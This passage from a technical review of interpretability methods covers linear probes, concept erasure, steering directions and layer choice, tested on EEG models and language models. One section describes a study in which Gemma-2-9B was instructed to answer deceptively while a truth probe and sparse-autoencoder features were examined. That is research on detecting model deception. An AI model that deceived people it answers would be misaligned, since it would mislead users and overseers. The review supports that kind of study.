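- The drop is still significant after a correction for testing 63 features in the same network and task.
- The drop is larger than the drop from removing a random subspace with as many dimensions as the feature.

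| Result | Units | Share of 945 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the test for use | 648 | 68.6% |
| Encoded only | 199 | 21.1% |
| Not encoded | 98 | 10.4% |

About three-quarters of the encoded units passed. The number of features that passed ranged from 6 of 63 (CSBrain on stress detection) to all 63 (LaBraM on seizure detection). Fifty features passed in all three networks on at least two tasks.

These results show that the networks' task scores often depend on directions that covary with familiar EEG features. It is much less certain that the scores depend on the named features themselves.

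### Correlated features

Erasing one feature damages every other feature that correlates with it. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, p and q, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The rest of the network reads only q. Erasing p by projection removes the direction (1, 0.9), given by the covariances of the two coordinates with p, and this direction mixes p and q. The second coordinate becomes (q − 0.9p)/1.81, which has 6% of its original variance and a correlation of 0.44 with q. The task score will fall, so p will appear to be in use although the network does not use it.

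LEACE reduces the damage but cannot prevent it. It would leave q − 0.9p in the second coordinate, with 19% of the original variance and the same correlation of 0.44 with q. No feature that covaries with p can survive linear erasure of p intact, and q covaries with p.

Many of the 63 features overlap. Standard deviation, root-mean-square amplitude and Hjorth activity (the variance) all measure the size of the signal. The audit groups features in the same family that correlate above 0.8, keeps the one with the largest drop in each group, and finds that the family totals hardly change. This guards against counting near-duplicates several times, but it does not identify which member of a group the network uses or account for correlations between families.

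For LaBraM on seizure detection, all 63 features passed, and the median drop was between 0.021 and 0.030 in each of the six families. A likely explanation for such similar drops is that the 63 erasures removed overlapping directions, or that the network is sensitive to many kinds of change at those layers. It would be surprising if the network relied almost equally on the shape of the wave, its complexity and the relations between channels.

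A more direct test would first erase the features correlated with the one being tested, then check whether erasing that feature lowers the score further. The audit could also give the feature's true value back to the network, as Elazar and colleagues did, and check whether the score recovers.

### The random subspace

The fourth condition requires only that the drop exceed the random control. The audit uses one random subspace for each unit, so a feature would pass about half the time even if erasing it did no more damage than erasing a typical random subspace of the same size. The other conditions test whether the drop is above zero, so they don't correct this weakness.

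Erasing the random subspace removes as many dimensions as erasing the feature, but not necessarily as much variance. Suppose the activations have 200 dimensions and a total variance of 200, and ten directions have a variance of 10 each. A random direction has an average variance of 1, so removing it takes away 0.5% of the total on average. Removing one of the ten strong directions takes away 5%. If the feature is readable from one of those ten, erasing it could cause a larger drop simply because it changes the activations more.

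The audit also builds erasers from shuffled property values and from random numbers, which provide a stricter control. These values covary with the activations by chance, usually most strongly along high-variance directions, so in the same example a one-dimensional eraser of this kind would remove about 2.6% of the variance. The audit records the drops from these controls but does not require the feature's drop to exceed them for its verdict. Requiring this, with many shuffles per unit, would be a simple improvement.

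### Linear content and unnatural activations

The audit fits a new ridge probe to the erased activations to check that the feature is gone. This check is almost certain to pass, because erasure sets the covariances to zero on the same training data that the new probe uses. It doesn't test for nonlinear traces. The audit's definition of the verdict doesn't depend on this check, although a later summary in the same paper lists it as a requirement.

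Erasure can also push activations into a range that the network never produces in normal operation. The later layers may then fail for reasons unrelated to the feature, which could well explain the largest drops in the audit. LaBraM's macro-F1 on TUSL is 0.700, and erasing any one of six features lowers it by the same 0.529, to about 0.17. TUSL has three classes, and a network that predicted the same class for every recording would score about 0.17 if the classes were equally common. The six features include the variability of slow waves, the relative power of fast waves and the coupling between frequencies. The identical drops suggest that each erasure made the network predict a single class for every recording, so they are poor evidence about any individual feature.

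The audit fits its erasers to activations averaged over channels, patches and time, but the later layers need the separate vectors. The protocol does not specify how to apply the erasers to those vectors. Projecting each one would also remove differences between patches and channels along the erased directions, which the average does not contain.

The audit's third stage trains a classifier only on the features that passed. On average, this classifier recovers 79.3% of the networks' advantage over random features. But a classifier trained on all 63 features does about as well in most cases. On sleep staging, for example, the classifier trained on all 63 scores 0.752, while those limited to features that passed score 0.741 to 0.754. These results show that the features are informative about the task, which they could be even if the networks never used them.

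The audit acknowledges several of these points. It limits its claims to the linearly decodable part of each feature and presents its results as evidence about the simpler projection, not about LEACE. It also notes that some features approximate the textbook versions, that its findings cover only three networks and five tasks, and that passing the test does not imply a biological mechanism.

### A truth probe in Gemma-2-9B

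A probe's direction can matter to the output even if many of its components do not. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied this in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to answer deceptively when labeling factual statements true or false. A linear probe at layer 20 separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98.

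They broke the activations down with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They ranked the dictionary's 16,384 directions, which they call features, once by how closely each aligns with the probe's weights and once by how strongly a small change in it affects the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common, though chance would give fewer than one.

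Removing features near the top of both rankings changed 13% of the model's answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the removal did not simply break it. The gap was smaller on data not used in the ranking, where removing shared features changed 12.2% of answers and removing probe-only features changed 8.5%.

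The comparison somewhat favours the shared features, because the second ranking already selects for influence on the output. However, the top features from that ranking alone changed only 5.4% of answers, so selecting for influence does not fully explain the result.

The size of the change doesn't explain the result either. Removing the 16 features most aligned with the probe changed fewer answers than removing the 16 shared features, even though they made up more of the activation's length (13.9% compared with 5.7%). A larger change to the activations need not have a larger effect, though matching the controls for variance is still sensible.

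The direction the probe found is still relevant to the network's answers, since removing the whole direction changed 18.1% of them. Tiwari and colleagues also selected 16 features by their contribution to the probe's output, which depends on how active each feature is as well as its alignment with the probe. Removing these features changed 17.6% of answers. The probe's weights are therefore misleading about individual features mainly when researchers ignore how active the features are.

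The direction of the changes is harder to interpret. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. Part of this imbalance arises because the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, so 12.1% of the "True" answers changed, compared with 4.4% of the "False" answers. Setting a feature to zero also removes its average contribution, which can shift every answer towards "False" without removing any information that distinguishes the statements. Replacing each feature with its mean would separate these effects. Tiwari and colleagues note that removing the features did not make the model more honest (its accuracy fell from 40% to 33%), and that their main results come from one model, one layer and one sparse autoencoder.

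### When erasure changes nothing

Ravichander and colleagues argue that a null result can be more informative than a drop in accuracy. If a network stays accurate after a researcher suppresses a property, the task doesn't need that property, whereas a drop can have many causes. This inference holds only if the suppression is complete, which linear erasure at one layer rarely achieves.

Later layers can recover information that a researcher has erased from an earlier one. Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech (12 classes) from one layer of BERT at a time, then trained new probes on the layers above. These probes lost only about 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy when the removal was from any of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points when it was from the upper layers. A small effect on the output after an early erasure is weak evidence that the network doesn't use part of speech,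 because later layers had recovered most of the information.

An erased property could come back in several ways. Other tokens' vectors may contain a copy, which attention can bring back if the researcher erased the property at only one position. The erased vector may also contain a nonlinear trace, as in the toy network, or later layers may compute the property again from its context. Linear copies within the same vector are not a cause, because the covariance includes all of them and the projection removes their shared signal.

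Training a probe on each later layer takes little compute and shows whether the property becomes readable again after erasure. If it does, the researcher can erase it at every layer, as Belrose and colleagues did. They fit the erasers in order, from the first layer to the last, because each erasure changes the activations at later layers. In some models, repeated erasure with LEACE made the activations grow until the output was no longer a number, so they had to blend LEACE with the simple projection to limit the growth.

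The network may also have used the property before the layer being probed. Elazar and colleagues suggest this for phrase boundaries, which could help BERT build its representation of a sentence in the middle layers and still be readable by a probe at the end of the network.

The effect may also be too small to detect. The audit labels a feature "encoded only" if it is encoded but fails any of the other conditions, so the label covers weak effects as well as absent ones. The audit's correction for multiple tests makes isolated effects especially hard to find. With 128 bootstrap resamples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/129, or 0.0078. The correction accepts the k smallest p-values if the largest of them is at most 0.05 × k/63. A feature with the smallest possible p-value therefore passes only if at least ten features, including itself, have similarly small p-values. If a network relied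 on just five of the 63 features, the audit would normally find none of them. More resamples would fix this by lowering the smallest possible p-value.

A null result therefore supports the limited claim that, on these inputs, the layers after the erasure do not need the linearly readable part of the property to achieve the same score. The claim becomes stronger if later probes stay at chance, the output probabilities stay the same, and the same procedure detects a property that the network is known to use.

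## Is the best layer or direction for reading also the best one for intervening?

To change a network's behaviour, researchers often take the layer where a probe scores highest and add a multiple of the probe's weight vector to the activations there, a method called steering. This assumes that the peak layer is the best place to intervene and that the probe's weights point along a direction the network uses, and either assumption can be false while the other is true.

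### Weights for predicting and directions of change

A probe's weights describe how to predict a property, not how the activation changes when the property changes. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, p = f + e and q = e, where f is the property and e is unrelated noise. The best probe has weights (1, −1), because subtracting q removes the noise from p. But q alone can't predict f, and raising f changes only p.

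Emneby and colleagues cite a precedent from neuroimaging, where Haufe and colleagues showed in 2014 that a decoder can give a large weight to a channel that contains no signal. Researchers can test such weights by intervening on an artificial network, which they could not do with brain recordings.

Emneby and colleagues ran such a test with their birth-year probes for Llama-2-7B. They compared an unpenalised probe's direction, a ridge probe's direction and a direction learned from interventions alone.

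### Swapping one coordinate between two inputs

The prompt gives a person's name followed by "was born in 19", so the model's next token is the digit for the decade. Take a base person born in the 1920s and a source person born in the 1980s, and let v be the direction under test, with length 1. At the last token of the name, the swap replaces the base activation's coordinate along v with the source's:

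a′ = a_base + (v·a_source − v·a_base) v

Everything perpendicular to v stays the same. The remaining layers then run as usual and give a probability P(d) for each digit d. The expected decade is Σ d·P(d). If the model uses v for birth years, the expected decade should move from about 2 towards 8. The intervention loss is the mean squared difference between the expected decade after the swap and the source's true decade.

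The third direction comes from distributed alignment search, which starts from a random v and adjusts it by gradient descent to minimise the intervention loss. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced this method to test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. They illustrate it with a tiny network that answers "yes" only if two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are both 1. Its hidden units are

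h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and it answers "yes" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Copying x₁ from the source should change the answer to "yes". Swapping only h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "no". But the coordinate along (0.94, 0.34) equals x₁, and swapping that gives 1.88, so the answer changes. Neither hidden unit represents x₁ by itself, but a direction across both does.

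A direction can pass every swap test even when the researcher is wrong about what it encodes. In a language task, Geiger and colleagues found a direction that behaved exactly as if it encoded whether one word implies another. On closer inspection, it consisted of separate representations of the two words. The original method also requires the researcher to choose how many dimensions to swap, but a later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns this number too.

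### Birth years in Llama-2-7B

| Direction | Probe error | Intervention loss | Variance along it | Angle to learned direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Ridge probe, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Learned from interventions | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

The probe errors are measured on the people the probes were fitted to, with birth years scaled to a variance of 1. The unpenalised probe had the lowest error, but swapping along its direction left the loss at 13.7, the same as with no swap. Swapping along the ridge probe's direction reduced the loss by about 91% as much as swapping along the learned direction. The learned direction was the best for intervening but the worst for reading, since its single coordinate accounts for only 31% of the variance in birth year, compared with 93% for the unpenalised probe.

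The unpenalised direction fails partly because people barely differ along it, a risk that the ridge penalty reduces. Two random people typically differ by about 0.2 along the unpenalised direction and 2.8 along the ridge direction, so a swap along the unpenalised direction hardly changes the activation. The result shows that natural variation along the unpenalised direction has no effect on the answer, but a much larger push, which someone steering the network could choose, might still have one.

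Several weak directions might still have an effect together. Emneby and colleagues therefore ran distributed alignment search within the 100 principal directions where the unpenalised probe had its largest weights, and found no direction that changed the answer. Those 100 directions contain only 34.8% of the probe's squared weight, so the search left the other 65.2% untested.

As λ grew, the ridge direction turned towards the learned direction and then away again. Chance covariances probably explain why it turned away. With a very large λ, the weight on each principal direction becomes proportional to that direction's covariance with birth year. The principal direction with the largest variance has a standard deviation of 160, so with 8,000 people its covariance with an unrelated property would typically be about 160/√8,000 = 1.8. A direction with a variance of 4 can't have a covariance above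 2, even if it tracks birth year perfectly. When the penalty is too strong, noise along the highest-variance directions can therefore get about as much weight as the signal along low-variance ones.

These results come from one language model, and for most figures Emneby and colleagues fitted and tested on the same data. This favours the learned direction most, because its 4,096 parameters were trained on the same loss used to score it. Its small lead over the ridge probe could be due to overfitting. They also chose the ridge probe's λ by its intervention loss, but choosing among about a dozen values is unlikely to explain why the ridge probe's loss is almost half that of the unpenalised probe.

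The intervention also gave only partial control, since a loss of 6.4 corresponds to a typical error of 2.5 decades. Some of this error is unavoidable because the loss uses the source's true birth decade, which the model may not know.

In the birth-year study, the ridge probe also predicted better than the unpenalised probe on held-out people, so an ordinary validation set would have favoured it too. The result therefore does not show that researchers need interventions to choose λ. The study does not report how well a probe intervenes when its λ is chosen for held-out prediction. That comparison would show whether using interventions to choose λ is worth the extra effort.

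### Good held-out prediction with no effect

The case for choosing λ by intervention is stronger in the study's other test, which used the small transformer with three hidden states to track, because the unpenalised probe predicted better than the penalised one even on held-out sequences.

To test the directions, Emneby and colleagues chose a target set of probabilities for the hidden states and made the smallest change to the activation that moved the probe's prediction to that target. They compared the network's next-symbol probabilities with the correct probabilities for that target. The intervention loss was 0.214 for the unpenalised probe, 0.0020 for the ridge probe and 0.0019 for the learned directions.

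The unpenalised probe's weights were so large that a tiny change to the activation shifted its prediction, though the same change hardly affected the network's output. Anyone using a validation set to choose between the two probes would have picked this one over the ridge probe. Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend finding a direction for intervening by trying a range of penalties and choosing the one with the best intervention effect.

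### When steering fades

Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, found a different failure in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model to rate how happy or sad a story seemed after each sentence, and trained penalised linear probes to predict the ratings from its activations. The probes predicted well at layer 9, with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. But adding a probe's weight vector at a single layer did not change the ratings. Probes at later layers detected the change at first, but it disappeared within a few layers. When the researchers steered every layer from 7 to 14, the effect lasted to the output.

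Their explanation is that later layers correct for a change made at one layer. However, steering at a single layer worked with a difference-in-means vector, which is the average activation for one group of examples minus the average for a contrasting group. This suggests the probe's direction was at least part of the problem. Steering eight layers also adds eight vectors instead of one, so the total intervention is larger.

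Difference-in-means vectors are closely related to ridge probes. If a share r of the examples belongs to group 1, and the two groups have mean activations μ₁ and μ₀, the covariance between the activations and group membership is

r(1 − r)(μ₁ − μ₀)

A difference-in-means vector therefore points in the same direction as a ridge probe with an extremely strong penalty. This may be why it avoids the low-variance directions that can distort an unpenalised probe.

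If steering along a probe's direction has no effect, swapping the whole activation can help show whether the problem is the layer or the direction. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), which studies syntax in language models, steering along a probe-derived direction had no effect at any strength. Replacing one input's entire activation with another's had an effect, but only at certain layers. Information at those layers could therefore change the output, but the probe's direction was not the right one to steer along.

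However, a successful whole-activation swap is weak evidence about any particular property. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) studied a model that names several candidate answers while it reasons. When they replaced the activation just before one candidate's name with the activation from just before another's, the model named the other candidate next in 70% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. As they point out, the activation just before a word has to contain what the model needs to produce that word, so this result is close to expected. In a check where steering should have changed the model's answers, it changed none of 400, so they do not compare steering with swapping.

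### Reading peaks and steering peaks

Emneby and colleagues chose the layer for their birth-year test by sweeping the layers of Llama-2-7B with 200 pairs of people. The swap worked best at layer 8, a quarter of the way through the model's 32 layers. They plot intervention loss and probe error for the ridge probe whose λ gave the best intervention at each layer, so the error curve may understate how readable birth year is there. Gurnee and Tegmark's curves for the same family of models are a better guide to reading alone. Their scores for dates kept rising until about mid-depth, so the best layer for the swap probably comes well before the best layers for reading.

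A likely reason is that the swap changes only the vector at the last token of the name. Attention copies the birth year from that vector to later tokens. After that, changing the vector no longer affects the answer, although a probe can still read the year from it.

In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) compared reading and steering across the layers of three models that accept text, audio and images. They scored reading by training emotion probes on audio or images and testing their accuracy on text. For steering, they added an emotion vector scaled to a fixed share of the activation's length, then used a separate classifier to measure how much that emotion increased in the generated text.

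| Model | Layers | Best layer for reading | Best layer for steering | Correlation between the curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.36 |

Layer 27 is the last layer of the Qwen model, because the numbering starts at 0. Steering there with a vector for joy raised the classifier's probability of joy by only 0.02, the same as a random vector. At layer 18, the joy vector raised it by 0.15. The 26-fold gap that Wang and colleagues report between good and bad layers compares steering at four layers with steering at one. Comparing single layers gives a ratio of about 7, which is imprecise because the smaller effect is indistinguishable from zero.

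The distances between the peaks also exaggerate the disagreement between reading and steering. In the Qwen model, the probes reached 95% of their best score by layer 20, the same layer where steering worked best. Their peak came seven layers later because their scores kept rising slightly. The rule discussed earlier of choosing the earliest layer that reads nearly as well as the best one would have picked the layer where steering peaked.

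Wang and colleagues suggest that steering needs a layer where the property is already readable and enough later layers to act on the change. They express this as a formula with two adjustable thresholds. When fitted to each model, the formula predicts the best steering layer exactly for Qwen and to within one layer for Phi-4, but it is off by nine layers for MiniCPM. The two successes are weak evidence for the formula, because it has two adjustable thresholds and predicts only one layer per model. The miss may be weak evidence against it, because steering MiniCPM for joy at four layers had no clear effect, so the model's steering peak could be largely noise.

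The idea would still explain why steering works poorly at the last layers. It is less clear that the best layers always lie between about half and three-quarters of the way through the network, as Wang and colleagues propose. An experiment on Llama-2-7B found a counterexample at layer 8, although the experiment changed a single token instead of steering generated text.

### An early reading peak in Llama-3.3-70B

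In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) probed for a property that the model has to infer, the expertise of the character it is replying to. Llama-3.3-70B wrote 28 research-planning dialogues between characters at four levels of expertise, who never stated their credentials. Probe accuracy was highest at layer 8 of 80, at 0.79 compared with 0.25 for guessing, and fell to near chance by layer 40.

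Okamoto and Sarti then took the difference between the activations in two dialogues that varied in this character's expertise, and added it at one layer. They measured the effect with a probe at the last layer. Adding the difference at layer 8 produced 1% of the full shift in the probe's output, while adding it at layer 36 produced 86%.

The measure is biased towards late layers, because a vector added to the running total near the end reaches the last layer almost unchanged, whether or not any layer uses it. A change at layer 8 passes through many more layers, which can weaken it and can also copy the original character's expertise back in from earlier tokens. The model's next-token probabilities hardly changed, with a divergence of about 10⁻⁸. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an early change fades, but weak evidence that a late change affects what the model writes.

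### When the two curves agree

The best layers for reading and steering sometimes coincide. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) compared probe accuracy with the benefit of steering in speech models. For speaker sex or gender in Whisper, the rank correlation between the two across layers was 0.004, with probe accuracy peaking at layer 9 and steering benefit at layer 23. For speaker age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64, and the peaks were at layers 13 and 12. Probe accuracy was therefore a useful guide to where to steer in HuBERT but not in Whisper, and the probe scores alone were not enough to tell the two cases apart.

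Probe accuracy can also be so high at every layer that it gives no guidance on which layer to choose. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish prompts about navigation from prompts about logic. Accuracy was 1.000 at every layer of Chameleon-7B and at least 0.999 at every layer of BAGEL, both multimodal models. The probes could succeed by recognising vocabulary alone, such as "left" or "True".

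The interventions gave very different results. Each removed the direction that separates text from images while the model worked on text alone. At layer 5 of Chameleon, this lowered navigation accuracy by 27.6 percentage points and raised logic accuracy by 5.6. BAGEL has separate routes for understanding and generating images. Removing the direction for its generation route specifically harmed navigation, but removing the one for its understanding route did not.

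Probes restricted to the direction being removed were more informative, at least in Chameleon. Their accuracy averaged 0.94 in layers 0 to 6, 0.98 in layers 7 to 15 and 0.68 after that. This correctly pointed to the first half of the network but did not single out layer 5. In BAGEL's understanding route, the same kind of probe reached 0.73 near the end, but removing the direction still had no selective effect.

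### Localisation and editing

A similar problem arises in editing facts stored in language models. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compares two operations on 652 facts in GPT-J. The first, causal tracing, adds noise to the subject of a sentence, restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers, and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns. The second changes one layer's weights so that the model gives a chosen false answer.

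Edits could change a fact at almost any layer tested, wherever tracing indicated it was stored. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. The tracing result added so little partly because average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which probably accounts for most of the variation.

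Causal tracing, unlike probing, is an intervention, yet its results did not predict where a different intervention would work. Researchers looking for the best layer for intervening should therefore test the kind of intervention they plan to use.

### When to run a separate intervention sweep

The main argument for intervening first at the layer where probes do best is that probing takes less computation. One pass over the data provides the activations for probes at every layer, whereas an intervention has to run the rest of the network again for each layer, direction and strength. Wang and colleagues used 375 examples for their probes but generated 16,800 texts to test single-layer steering for three emotions in one model. Zhang and colleagues recommend starting with a probe sweep for this reason and intervening first where a probe on the candidate direction does well. Zhou also uses a probe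 sweep to choose a band of three layers in which to define steering directions.

A separate intervention sweep is worth running when the aim is to change the network's behaviour, when the reading curve is nearly flat, or when intervening at its peak has no effect. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* uses probe scores to pick one layer for detecting a behaviour, but steers the block of five neighbouring layers with the largest total effect on the output, because that effect is spread over several layers.

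A researcher can first test every fourth layer, which takes eight interventions per direction in a 32-layer network, and then test the layers around the best one. Each layer needs a random direction of the same length as a control. Choosing the layer with the largest effect creates the same upward bias as choosing the layer with the highest probe score, so the final estimate should come from inputs not used to choose the layer.

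The EEG audit erased each feature only at its peak layer, so some of the features it labels "encoded only" might affect the output if erased at another layer. A sweep across layers could test this.
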